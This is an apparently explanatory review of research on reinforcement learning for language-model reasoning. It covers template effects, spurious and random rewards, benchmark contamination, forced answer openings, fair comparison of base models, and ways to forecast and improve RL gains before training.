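Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, so that adding a template makes the input less like the pretraining text. When they trained the 1.5B model with each template on a suitable set of problems, it reached an average of about 40 percent every time. Training therefore added about 32 points with the R1 template and about 7 points without a template, although it started from the same model and ended at nearly the same accuracy. Much of the 32-point gain was recovery of accuracy that the model had lost because of the R1 template.

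Liu and colleagues also found self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, before reinforcement learning. It already wrote "wait", "Aha" and remarks about checking the problem. They counted a passage as self-reflection only when a keyword search and a language model both identified it. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without. So the "aha moment" in R1-Zero's training was at least partly an increase in self-reflection that the base model already showed.

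Liu and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, the weaker model on Countdown, suggests that a base model can fail to improve under reinforcement learning because it knows too little for its search to succeed, as well as because it doesn't search. Reinforcement learning on mathematics barely improved Llama at first, but worked much better after continued pretraining on mathematical text. Text made of joined questions and answers also helped. Gandhi and colleagues found that mathematical text without the four behaviours did little for Llama on Countdown. The two results are compatible because Countdown needs almost no mathematical knowledge, while the tests that Liu and colleagues used need a lot.

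Llama's answers also grew longer during GRPO training, which could easily be mistaken for more exploration. Liu and colleagues trace much of this growth to the way GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets half the penalty per token of one of 1,000 tokens, so the model learns to write longer wrong answers. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, also removes this division, and it largely prevented the growth.

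### Gains from rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when trained with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. They trained the model using GRPO with several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
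|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers, one training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Right format only | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues stress that the result depends on the model family. Rewards of this kind often failed to improve Llama3 or OLMo2 models. A researcher who tested a new training method only on Qwen could therefore see a large gain even if the method did nothing useful.

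Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a side effect of clipping, which limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability. With a 20 percent limit, a rewarded token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, but one with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The update can therefore favour what the model already tends to do, even when rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often writes code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Under spurious rewards, the share of its answers with code rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent, which would raise accuracy if answers with code are more often right.

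Later papers dispute this explanation. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question still open, partly because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The main alternative is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for this explanation and repeats the experiment with random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for a popular wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from their first 60 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8 percent. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated test.

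This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500. It is weaker evidence about what random rewards do, since memorisation doesn't explain why random rewards should help a model recall the text. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tries to explain this by locating layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats a question as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards, which real learning would also produce.

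Other findings don't fit an account based only on Qwen's code or its memory:

- In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks, although it almost never wrote code before or after training.
- Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that spurious rewards can help outside contaminated settings. Their evidence that the training problems were clean is that Qwen's published list of sources does not include them, which is reassuring but not proof.
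- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from pretraining and one from mid-training, on exactly the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. The results differed, so something in the model being trained matters besides which rollouts happen to get a reward.

The simplest part of the explanation may be a poor baseline. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later report from the team behind the original experiment, describes a "spurious prompt" that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4 percent on MATH-500 over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Liu and colleagues raised the same model by 18.4 points by removing the Qwen template. Both figures are close to the 21.4 points from random rewards. The model could evidently do much better than its default score suggested, and many different changes could produce the improvement.

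Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, starting with this one, against official scores and a standardised set of evaluations called Sober Reasoning. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the base model when the base model is given worked examples or asked to reason step by step. Neither prompting method requires training, so a gain that prompting can match is a poor reason to choose one base model over another.

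### A forced opening of two tokens

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller intervention, fixing the first two tokens of every answer and letting the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line and the second was "Okay". This opening raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for a version its developers trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72 to 87 percent.

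To find such openings, they took the 20 that the model was most likely to produce and used each one to sample 16 answers to each of 30 problems. They kept the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often, so they didn't need to know the correct answers. They then used that opening for every problem and test.

The comparison with reinforcement learning looks different on other tests.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B | With forced opening | After reinforcement learning |
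|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 |

With the opening, the base model equals or beats the trained model on the easier tests, but it recovers only part of the gain on the four harder ones, including about half on the 2024 AIME. The change in how Olmo begins its answers can therefore account for the whole gain on MATH-500, one of the most widely used tests, but the result does not show that this is all reinforcement learning changes.

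The effect of the opening fits the division of success into access and execution. Without any intervention, Olmo-3-7B began 29 percent of its answers with a full stop and a blank line, and 71.6 percent of those were correct. It began 56 percent with a full stop and a single line break, and 24.8 percent of those were correct. The remaining 15 percent had other openings, and 45.6 percent of those were correct. The model's overall accuracy in that sample was 41.5 percent. On problems where both kinds of opening occurred, answers that started with the blank line were correct 47 percentage points more often than the rest, so problem difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

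Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the good opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in a 300-step GRPO run by Wang and colleagues. The base and trained models differed most in their predictions for the first two tokens and very little afterwards. When the base model continued from an opening that the trained model had written, it matched the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500, which suggests that the small later differences did not add up over thousands of tokens to a difference in accuracy.

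Longer answers don't explain the improvement either. The opening raised the average length from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings made answers twice that long and lowered accuracy below that of no forced opening. When Wang and colleagues cut off all answers at the same length, the forced opening was better at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

The association between "Okay" and careful reasoning comes from the training data. The word opens 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning texts in Olmo's mid-training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the mid-training. Accuracy when the model was forced to begin with "Chicken" rose from 2.4 to 37.2 percent, close to the same model's 38.3 percent with "Okay". When they also attached "Okay" to short lists of questions, the model responded to "Okay" by writing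 another question, and accuracy fell to 0.2 percent.

### What it means for a base model to lack a behaviour

Wang and colleagues searched 2,000 answers per opening for phrases such as "let me double-check". These phrases appeared in 97 percent of Olmo's answers that began with "Okay" and 5 percent of those that began with "To". Someone who measured only the answers beginning with "To" would conclude that the model rarely checks its work, although the same weights produced both sets. Researchers who claim that a base model lacks a behaviour therefore need to state which prompt and opening they used.

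In Gandhi and colleagues' study, too, priming may have taught Llama to backtrack, or it may have made Llama more likely to start the kind of answer in which it could already backtrack. Their results fit both explanations. Searching for effective openings before priming Llama would help to distinguish them.

The limited evidence on Llama-3.1-8B suggests a real lack of skill. With the prompt used to train Olmo, 94 percent of its responses contained no final answer that the grader could find, and no opening that Wang and colleagues tried raised its accuracy above 2 percent. With four worked examples, its accuracy reached 18.7 percent, and adding the openings lowered it slightly. But nobody can try every opening, so a failed search shows only that the behaviour is hard to bring out.

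Reinforcement learning also depends on how often a model shows the behaviour without help. Olmo's good opening had a probability of 0.14, so 91 percent of groups of 16 would contain it at least once. "Okay" without the blank line works almost as well when forced, with an accuracy of 74.9 percent, but its probability at the start of an answer is about 0.000013. The 300-step run sampled 153,600 rollouts, so about two would have started that way. If that had been Olmo's only route to careful reasoning, it would almost certainly not have learned to use this skill during training. Someone choosing a base model needs to know how it performs both by default and with the best opening, because a large gap between the two suggests trying a simple change to the prompt before any training.

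### How to compare base models fairly

A fair comparison tests every model both under a common setup and under the setup that suits it best. Results from the common setup show what happens when someone puts a new model into an existing pipeline, while results from the best setup give a better estimate of what the model can do.

1. **Use the same problems and check for contamination.** Include problems published after every model's training data ends. For older problems, give each model the first 60 percent of the text and count how often it reproduces the rest. If one model does this far more often than the others, leave those problems out of the comparison for all of them.

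2. **Try several prompts and openings.** No template, each developer's own template and a few worked examples are a reasonable minimum. A search like the one by Wang and colleagues takes 9,600 rollouts per model and prompt (20 openings, 30 problems and 16 answers each), about 6 percent of what their 300-step training run used. Choose the prompt and opening on separate problems, or the best of many will look better than it is.

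3. **Grade all answers by the same rules.** Report how many contain no answer that the grader can find, since these may reflect format more than reasoning. Graders differ in small ways that matter. As *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes, the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math takes an extra step on multiple-choice questions and looks for a letter in the text if the normal extraction doesn't find one.

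4. **Give every model the same token budget.** It is enough to sample once with a generous limit and then score the same answers again at several shorter ones. Report the share of answers that reach each limit, because a model that loses many answers this way may need a larger budget more than it needs training.

5. **Take enough samples.** Olmo-3-7B averaged 12.0 percent on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points between single passes through the test. For the trained version, the standard deviation was 5.9 points. The difference between one pass of each would therefore vary by nearly 8 points through sampling alone, or about 1.4 points with 32 passes. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the trained Qwen-2.5-Math-7B scored 40.0 percent on this test in a single run and 24.0 percent on average over 32. More samples don't make up for having only 30 problems, so use several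 tests and compare the models problem by problem.

6. **Repeat the training with different random seeds.** Extra samples from one trained model show nothing about how another training run would have turned out. Keep the algorithm and number of rollouts the same, but check the share of informative groups for each model at the start. If it is near zero for one of them, add a second comparison with problems matched to each model's ability.

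7. **Include a run with random rewards.** If it produces most of the gain, the correct answers contributed little that the model could not have reached by other means. Measure all gains from the best score that the untrained model achieved with any prompt or opening, as well as from its default score. For Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500, the gain is about 33 points from the default and slightly below zero from the best opening, while on the 2024 AIME it is 23 points from the default and still 12 from the best opening.

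## How to estimate the gain from reinforcement learning before training

Measuring a model with 64 rollouts on each of 500 problems takes 32,000 rollouts and no weight updates. That is about a fifth of the 153,600 rollouts that Wang and colleagues sampled in their 300-step run on Olmo-3-7B, and many training runs are far longer. It therefore makes sense to measure several candidate models before training one.

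Researchers can use such measurements to predict either the final accuracy or the gain. A model that goes from 50 to 60 percent ends up higher than one that goes from 20 to 45 percent, but gains less. Researchers have predicted final accuracy much better than gains. Most of their evidence comes from comparing versions of a single model, so it gives little indication of whether, for example, a Qwen model will end up ahead of a Llama model.

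### Fine-tuned models with misleading scores

Developers often fine-tune several versions of a model on worked solutions, then apply reinforcement learning to the one that scores highest. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether this is a good way to choose. They fine-tuned many versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct and trained each with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per problem. Some experiments varied the number of examples and the number of passes through them, while others varied which examples the model saw, such as the shortest solutions, the longest or a random sample. The project took more than a million GPU-hours.

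The version of a model that scored best before reinforcement learning often did not score best afterwards. Mistral's score after fine-tuning rose for up to four passes through the same data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving at two passes. Fine-tuning on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly, but those models ended up well behind models trained on solutions of varied length.

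Pass@64, estimated from 256 rollouts per problem, and the loss on held-out reasoning examples were better predictors. This loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token of solutions it has not trained on. It rises when a model overfits, even if the model's scores are still improving.

The table shows how well each measurement predicted average accuracy on seven mathematics tests after reinforcement learning. The first number is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right. The number in brackets is R². To calculate it, Kang and colleagues fitted a line to about half of the versions and used it to predict the rest. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

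| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 (0.57) | 0.94 (0.88) | 0.95 (0.87) |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.78 (0.29) | 0.90 (0.79) | 0.92 (0.57) |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 (0.58) | – | 0.94 (0.92) |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.70 (0.73) | – | 0.98 (0.98) |

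The last two rows have no entries for loss because each set of examples has its own held-out set, and losses on different text aren't comparable. The R² values in the second row are uncertain because they come from only ten versions of Mistral and varied widely depending on which versions were used for the fit.

Pass@64 probably works better because it counts problems that the model solves only occasionally, and reinforcement learning can make those successes more common. Further training passes through the same solutions can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves without helping it solve new ones.

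Qwen3-4B-Base is an exception to these results. Fine-tuning raised its scores substantially, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning mostly stayed the same or fell. Kang and colleagues left this model out of their fits, so the correlations describe only models for which more or better fine-tuning made a clear difference to the final result. They also used the best score from several runs and checkpoints, which a single run may not reach.

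*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Across five fine-tuned checkpoints of a Qwen model, with three random seeds each, pass@1 before GRPO correlated at −0.75 with the best pass@10 during GRPO. The correlation was +0.57 for pass@64 and +0.69 for entropy. The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 before GRPO reached the lowest pass@10 during it. However, five checkpoints are too few to support a general rule, and pass@10 favours models with varied answers.

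### Reinforcement learning from unfinished base models

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran GRPO directly, fine-tuned on one worked solution per problem, or fine-tuned and then ran GRPO.

Direct reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning first, worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2 percent of GSM8K, and GRPO raised this to about 18 percent. From 10 billion tokens onwards, direct GRPO did about as well on GSM8K as fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

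Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. Bansal and colleagues suggest using base pass@k as a low-compute test of whether reinforcement learning will help. Their evidence is weaker than that of Kang and colleagues, because later checkpoints are better at almost everything, so many other measures of progress would show the same pattern.

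Base accuracy also predicted the size of the gain poorly. A 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same text scored higher on MATH than the smaller model before and after GRPO, but did not gain more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gains.

For some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, whether GRPO succeeded also depended on the random seed. Two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint had almost identical training rewards, but one improved a lot on GSM8K while the other gained little in pass@1 and its pass@32 fell. The main results use the successful seeds, so they show what early reinforcement learning can achieve rather than what a single run is likely to achieve.

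Bansal and colleagues found that GRPO's effect on pass@32 depended on whether they fine-tuned the model first. Without fine-tuning, GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When they fine-tuned first, that step raised pass@32 considerably, and GRPO then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the earlier fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning itself, causes the narrowing.

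That conclusion may be too strong. The two routes led to similar pass@32 from 10 billion tokens onwards, so GRPO may have widened the range of solved problems in one case only because fine-tuning had not already done so. The comparison before and after training is also less exact because the unfinished base models saw eight worked examples in the prompt during testing, while the trained models saw none. A forecast should use the pass@k of the model that reinforcement learning will start from, which is the fine-tuned model rather than the base model if fine-tuning comes first.

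### A scaling law from chess

Pretraining many language models from scratch is expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, written as sequences of moves. They then fine-tuned the models on chains of thought made of possible continuations and ran GRPO on puzzles. A rollout received a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

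From 36 runs with models of 20 to 680 million parameters, they derived a formula for accuracy after reinforcement learning:

R(C, N, T) = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and L the loss on held-out games after pretraining. C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The first term, f(L), is therefore the predicted accuracy after that much reinforcement learning, and g(N, T) is how much accuracy rises with each tenfold increase in C. The two functions are

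f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 e^(−12.85 L) and g(N, T) = a + b log₁₀ T + c log₁₀ N.

With these values, lowering the pretraining loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the predicted accuracy from 24 to 43 percent. When Shen and colleagues refitted the formula, leaving out one model size at a time, b was between 0.016 and 0.019 and c between 0.004 and 0.014. Multiplying the pretraining data by ten therefore adds nearly 2 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and multiplying the number of parameters by ten adds about 1 point.

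To test the formula, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted its result from the others. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point if they knew the run's pretraining loss and 1.9 points if they had to predict the loss too. When they left out all the runs of the largest model, the error for those runs was 4.8 points. This error is the most relevant for predicting a larger model's results from smaller ones.

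The formula was much worse at predicting how accuracy changed within a run. When the loss also had to be predicted, the median R² within a run was −0.86, so a flat line at the run's average accuracy would have fitted a typical run better. Shen and colleagues point out that some runs barely changed, which makes even small errors look large by this measure. But even before any reinforcement learning, pretraining loss ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of −0.92. Much of the formula's success therefore comes from identifying which models are already strong.

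The pattern also held on mathematics for 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss were more accurate after reinforcement learning, and those with more pretraining improved faster. Their losses were comparable because all 14 came from one model and one body of text. Losses can't be compared between Qwen and Llama models, which split text into tokens differently and were trained on different data. Pretraining loss can therefore help developers decide when to stop pretraining, but not which model family to choose.

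Shen and colleagues also looked at how reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of individual moves in a 50-million-parameter model. On easy puzzles, it mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often moved a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the top three, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that the model already ranked first. This may be why pass@1 rose in the larger models while pass@16 barely changed.

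A move with a probability of 4 percent has a 93 percent chance of appearing at least once in 64 samples. Sampling before training could therefore find many moves with probabilities below 5 percent, though it would not show which of them training will strengthen.

### Predicting which problems will improve

Averages can hide large differences between problems. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compares 18 trained versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5-Math. It focuses on problems that the starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10 percent of its rollouts.

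Largely the same problems in this set improved across runs by different groups, with different algorithms and data. From this consistency, Duan estimated that a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gain. But the correlation between the two starting models' gains was only 0.25. Which problems improve therefore depends heavily on the starting model, and a general label such as "medium difficulty" doesn't capture most of that dependence.

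Measurements taken before training only partly predicted its results. Duan tried the starting success rate, the probability the model gave to a correct solution, the accuracy of a larger model, and combinations of these. The best of them explained 30 percent of the predictable variation in gains for one starting model and 24 percent for the other. For final accuracy, the figures were 54 and 58 percent. The starting success rate alone correlated with the gains at only 0.19 and 0.29, no doubt partly because the study covered a narrow range of success rates.

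The gains of an existing trained version of the same starting model predicted the gains of a new run better than all the other signals combined. The average correlation was 0.52 for the first model and 0.34 for the second, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the other signals. Some of that advantage came from calculating both sets of gains from the same estimate of the starting model's performance. With separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, which were still higher than those for the other signals. If a trained version of the model has already been released, it is therefore worth sampling too.

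### Sampling 64 rollouts per problem

The following procedure gives the main figures that these studies support, apart from the losses.

1. Pick a few hundred problems at random from the planned training set, and a separate set for testing. Use the prompt, temperature and token budget of the planned run.
2. Sample 64 rollouts per problem from each candidate model. Record how many were correct and how many hit the token limit.
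3. Calculate pass@1, pass@8 and pass@64 from these same rollouts, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends, instead of sampling again for each k.
4. Count the problems with no successes, with mixed results (the likeliest to give informative groups) and with 64 successes.

Here are invented results for two models on 200 problems.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No successes in 64 | 100 problems | 60 problems |
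| Mixed results | 60 problems, each solved 32 times | 130 problems, each solved 16 times |
| 64 successes in 64 | 40 problems | 10 problems |
| pass@1 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| pass@64 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Share of problems with mixed results | 30% | 65% |
| Expected share of informative groups of eight | 30% | 59% |

Model A is better now, but Model B is probably the better candidate for training. Model B solved 40 more problems at least once, and twice as many of its groups would be informative. Kang and colleagues' results support this choice if A and B are versions of the same model. If they come from different families, the choice is only a reasonable guess, and a pilot run is more important.

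The share of problems with mixed results should not be used alone to rank models. A problem with one success in 64 rollouts counts as mixed, but if those rollouts were split into groups of eight, only one of the eight groups would include the success. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion*, the expected spread of rewards within a group predicted the outcome of training as badly as pass@1 did, both with a correlation of −0.75. Mixed results show whether the model has something to learn from at the start of training, while pass@64 better indicates how much it might improve.

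With exactly 64 rollouts per problem, pass@64 is the share of problems solved at least once. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, because a problem that the model rarely solves may count as solved in one set of 64 rollouts and not in the next. The choice of problems adds noise too, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points for Model B. If two candidates have close scores, sampling 256 rollouts per problem, as Kang and colleagues did, is worthwhile.

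### What zero successes in 64 means

A problem with no successes in 64 rollouts may still be solvable. The upper limit on its success rate p, at 95 percent confidence, comes from setting the chance of 64 failures in a row, (1 − p)^64, equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 0.046.

A model that fails a problem 64 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 4.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 31 percent of groups of eight attempts would include both successes and failures, which is enough to learn from. The true rate could also be one in a million, and 64 attempts are too few to tell these cases apart. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent or more at the same confidence would take 299 failures in a row.

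Testing many problems together gives a tighter limit on their average success rate. If a model fails all 6,400 rollouts across 100 problems, its average success rate on them is below about 0.05 percent, at the same confidence. This works only with new rollouts, because reusing the failures that were used to select the problems makes them look harder than they are.

### Running a short pilot

Sampling can't show whether the grader, learning rate or reward will cause trouble, so the next step is a short training run with the most promising candidates. In the Countdown experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, Qwen's scores began to climb only around step 30, so a 20-step pilot would have ended before the improvement. About 100 steps with two or three random seeds seems a sensible minimum for a small model.

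The pilot should use the same token budget as the full run, because *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found that when the starting model often runs out of tokens, most of the change comes from finishing within the budget. The pilot should also measure accuracy on held-out problems, because the two seeds that Bansal and colleagues compared had similar training reward but different test results.

Kang and colleagues warn that the fastest early improvement doesn't always lead to the best final result, so the model that improves fastest in the pilot may not be the best choice. The chess formula suggests extrapolating cautiously, by assuming that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If accuracy rises from 30 percent at step 10 to 34 percent at step 100, and each step takes the same compute, this method forecasts 38 percent at step 1,000. Assuming the same gain per step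 instead would give 74 percent. Even the lower forecast is too high if the model is already approaching its limit.

Someone choosing among many fine-tuned versions of one model can run reinforcement learning to completion on a few and use the results to predict the final accuracy of the rest. Kang and colleagues did this by fitting a line between pass@64 before reinforcement learning and accuracy after it. For 17 versions of Llama that differed in their fine-tuning examples, they predicted the other 14 from three complete runs, with an average R² of 0.89.

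The rollouts sampled from the starting model are worth keeping because they will later help to work out how many attempts by that model are equivalent to one rollout from the trained model.

### When the forecast fails

**Tasks that are too easy or too hard** leave little gain to predict. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave models a small program and its output, and trained them to find two inputs that would produce that output. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8 percent after only 20 training steps, so a longer run could hardly improve its score. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 27.1 percent after training. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that their larger models soon levelled off on the easiest puzzles, and the estimated rate of improvement fell.

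When a model never solves a task, it helps to test the steps separately. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, did this with small language models on artificial tasks that combine several simple skills. Some models performed every step reliably but did not improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined steps, they produced some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains. Good results on the separate steps therefore show that the model's difficulty lies in combining skills it already has, but they don't guarantee that reinforcement learning will work. If the model fails the steps as well, it may lack the skills, or the test may have split the task in a way that doesn't match how the model approaches it.

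Guessing can make a model look promising even when it can't solve the problems. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@64 of almost exactly 1. Nearly every problem has both correct and incorrect rollouts, so all the figures in the table look excellent. Qu recommends checking the reasoning in a random sample of successful rollouts and reporting how many were false successes. Checking matters most for problems with only one or two successes, where a few lucky guesses can change pass@64 a great deal. Guessing is less of a problem with open-ended questions, but it can still succeed when the answer is a small whole number.

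**A strategy can work in training and fail elsewhere.** In Pang and Wang's main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached about 91 percent accuracy on unseen programs that resembled the training ones. It worked out the input step by step from the code in 85 percent of its answers to these, but in only 48 percent of its answers to programs whose input and output differed in length. In the rest, it guessed whole inputs one after another, often until it ran out of tokens, and its accuracy was 6 percent.

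Pang and Wang then trained the same starting model on an equal mix of these problems and problems with exactly one valid input. Its accuracy on the familiar kind of program was about the same as before, but on the programs that changed the length, it reasoned step by step in 91 percent of its answers and was much more accurate. No measurement of the starting model could have predicted this difference, because both runs began with the same model. A pilot run could detect it, but only if the test set includes problems that are longer than the training problems or built differently, and if someone reads the chains of thought to see how the model solves them.

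## How to change a base model's exploration before reinforcement learning

Easier problems and larger groups give GRPO more successes to learn from, but they don't change the starting model. If that model almost never solves the target problems, or uses only one approach to them, developers can first mid-train it on a large amount of reasoning text, fine-tune it on a smaller set of demonstrations, or run an initial stage of reinforcement learning that rewards partial progress as well as correct answers. Each method is meant to make productive rollouts common enough for ordinary RLVR to reinforce them.

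### Mid-training Llama on mathematics

Mid-training makes a model more likely to write whatever the new training text contains, including facts, methods and habits such as checking its work. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, the base model that did poorly on Countdown.

An initial experiment used GRPO to train Llama and Qwen2.5-3B on the same mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. Qwen's answers gradually grew longer and its scores rose. Llama typically opened with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely improved, and on GSM8K they fell.

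Wang and colleagues then mid-trained Llama on different 20-billion-token mixtures and repeated the reinforcement learning on each resulting model. Two collections of mathematical web pages, MegaMath-Web-Pro and FineMath-4plus, raised Llama's scores by similar amounts before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then improved the MegaMath model a lot but only slightly improved the FineMath model, which produced the same empty answer boxes and repetition as before. Replacing a tenth of the web text with short worked solutions helped only when the mixture also included 1 percent ordinary instruction-following conversations.

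Long chains of thought helped more than short solutions but made training unstable, as answers suddenly became much longer and scores dropped. A more explicit prompt delayed the problem. Raising the token budget in stages worked better, with 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps, 4,096 until step 320 and 8,192 until step 400.

The final recipe first trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly filtered mathematical web pages, which raised its average on four mathematics tests from 10.6 to 21.7 percent. The second stage used 20 billion tokens, of which 30 percent were questions with long solutions, short solutions or both. It raised the average to 23.5 percent with long solutions, 25.5 with short ones and 27.3 with both. After GRPO, however, the long-solution version did best and roughly matched Qwen2.5-3B. Scores before reinforcement learning also failed to predict which version would do best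 after it in the fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues.

Some of this gain comes from distillation, because part of the long-solution data came from DeepSeek's reasoning models. Wang and colleagues found that question sets similar to the tests worked best, so the recipe may help less on unfamiliar kinds of problems. They mid-trained 1B, 3B and 8B versions but ran reinforcement learning only on the 1B and 3B versions.

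The main drawback of mid-training is the computation it requires. Generating a token and learning from it in GRPO takes about 4/3 as many arithmetic operations as learning from a token of existing text, according to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025). At that rate, mid-training on 220 billion tokens takes as much computation as about 40 million full-length rollouts in the *OctoThinker* setup, or some 20,000 training steps. That is reasonable for a developer who will reuse the model many times, but hard to justify for a single reinforcement learning run.

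### Dividing a budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning

Only Meta and Alibaba know exactly what data Llama and Qwen were pretrained on. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations in the solution, which ranged from 2 to 10 in pretraining. With 128 attempts per problem, the models solved nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

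They then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. Training on problems requiring 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems beyond the pretraining range. Rewards stagnated when the training problems were much easier or much harder, as expected, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward.

A second experiment tested how much prior exposure a model needs. In pretraining, the models saw problems of every length in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as a school. Half of the reinforcement learning problems came from each setting. When the second setting made up 0.1 percent or less of pretraining, the models did not learn to solve its longer problems. At 1 percent, they learned to solve even those with 20 operations. Here, 1 percent amounts to about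 100 million tokens of very uniform text, so it isn't a general threshold. Still, the result suggests that mid-training can teach a model the basic steps and reinforcement learning can then teach it to combine them.

The third experiment divided a fixed budget between mid-training and GRPO. Both used problems with 11 to 14 operations, and mid-training also included some easier ones to prevent forgetting. In the main comparison, a mixture of the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. But that comparison sets 1 billion tokens of mid-training against 100 steps of GRPO, which the paper's formula equates to 2.1 billion tokens, so it's unclear whether the budgets matched.

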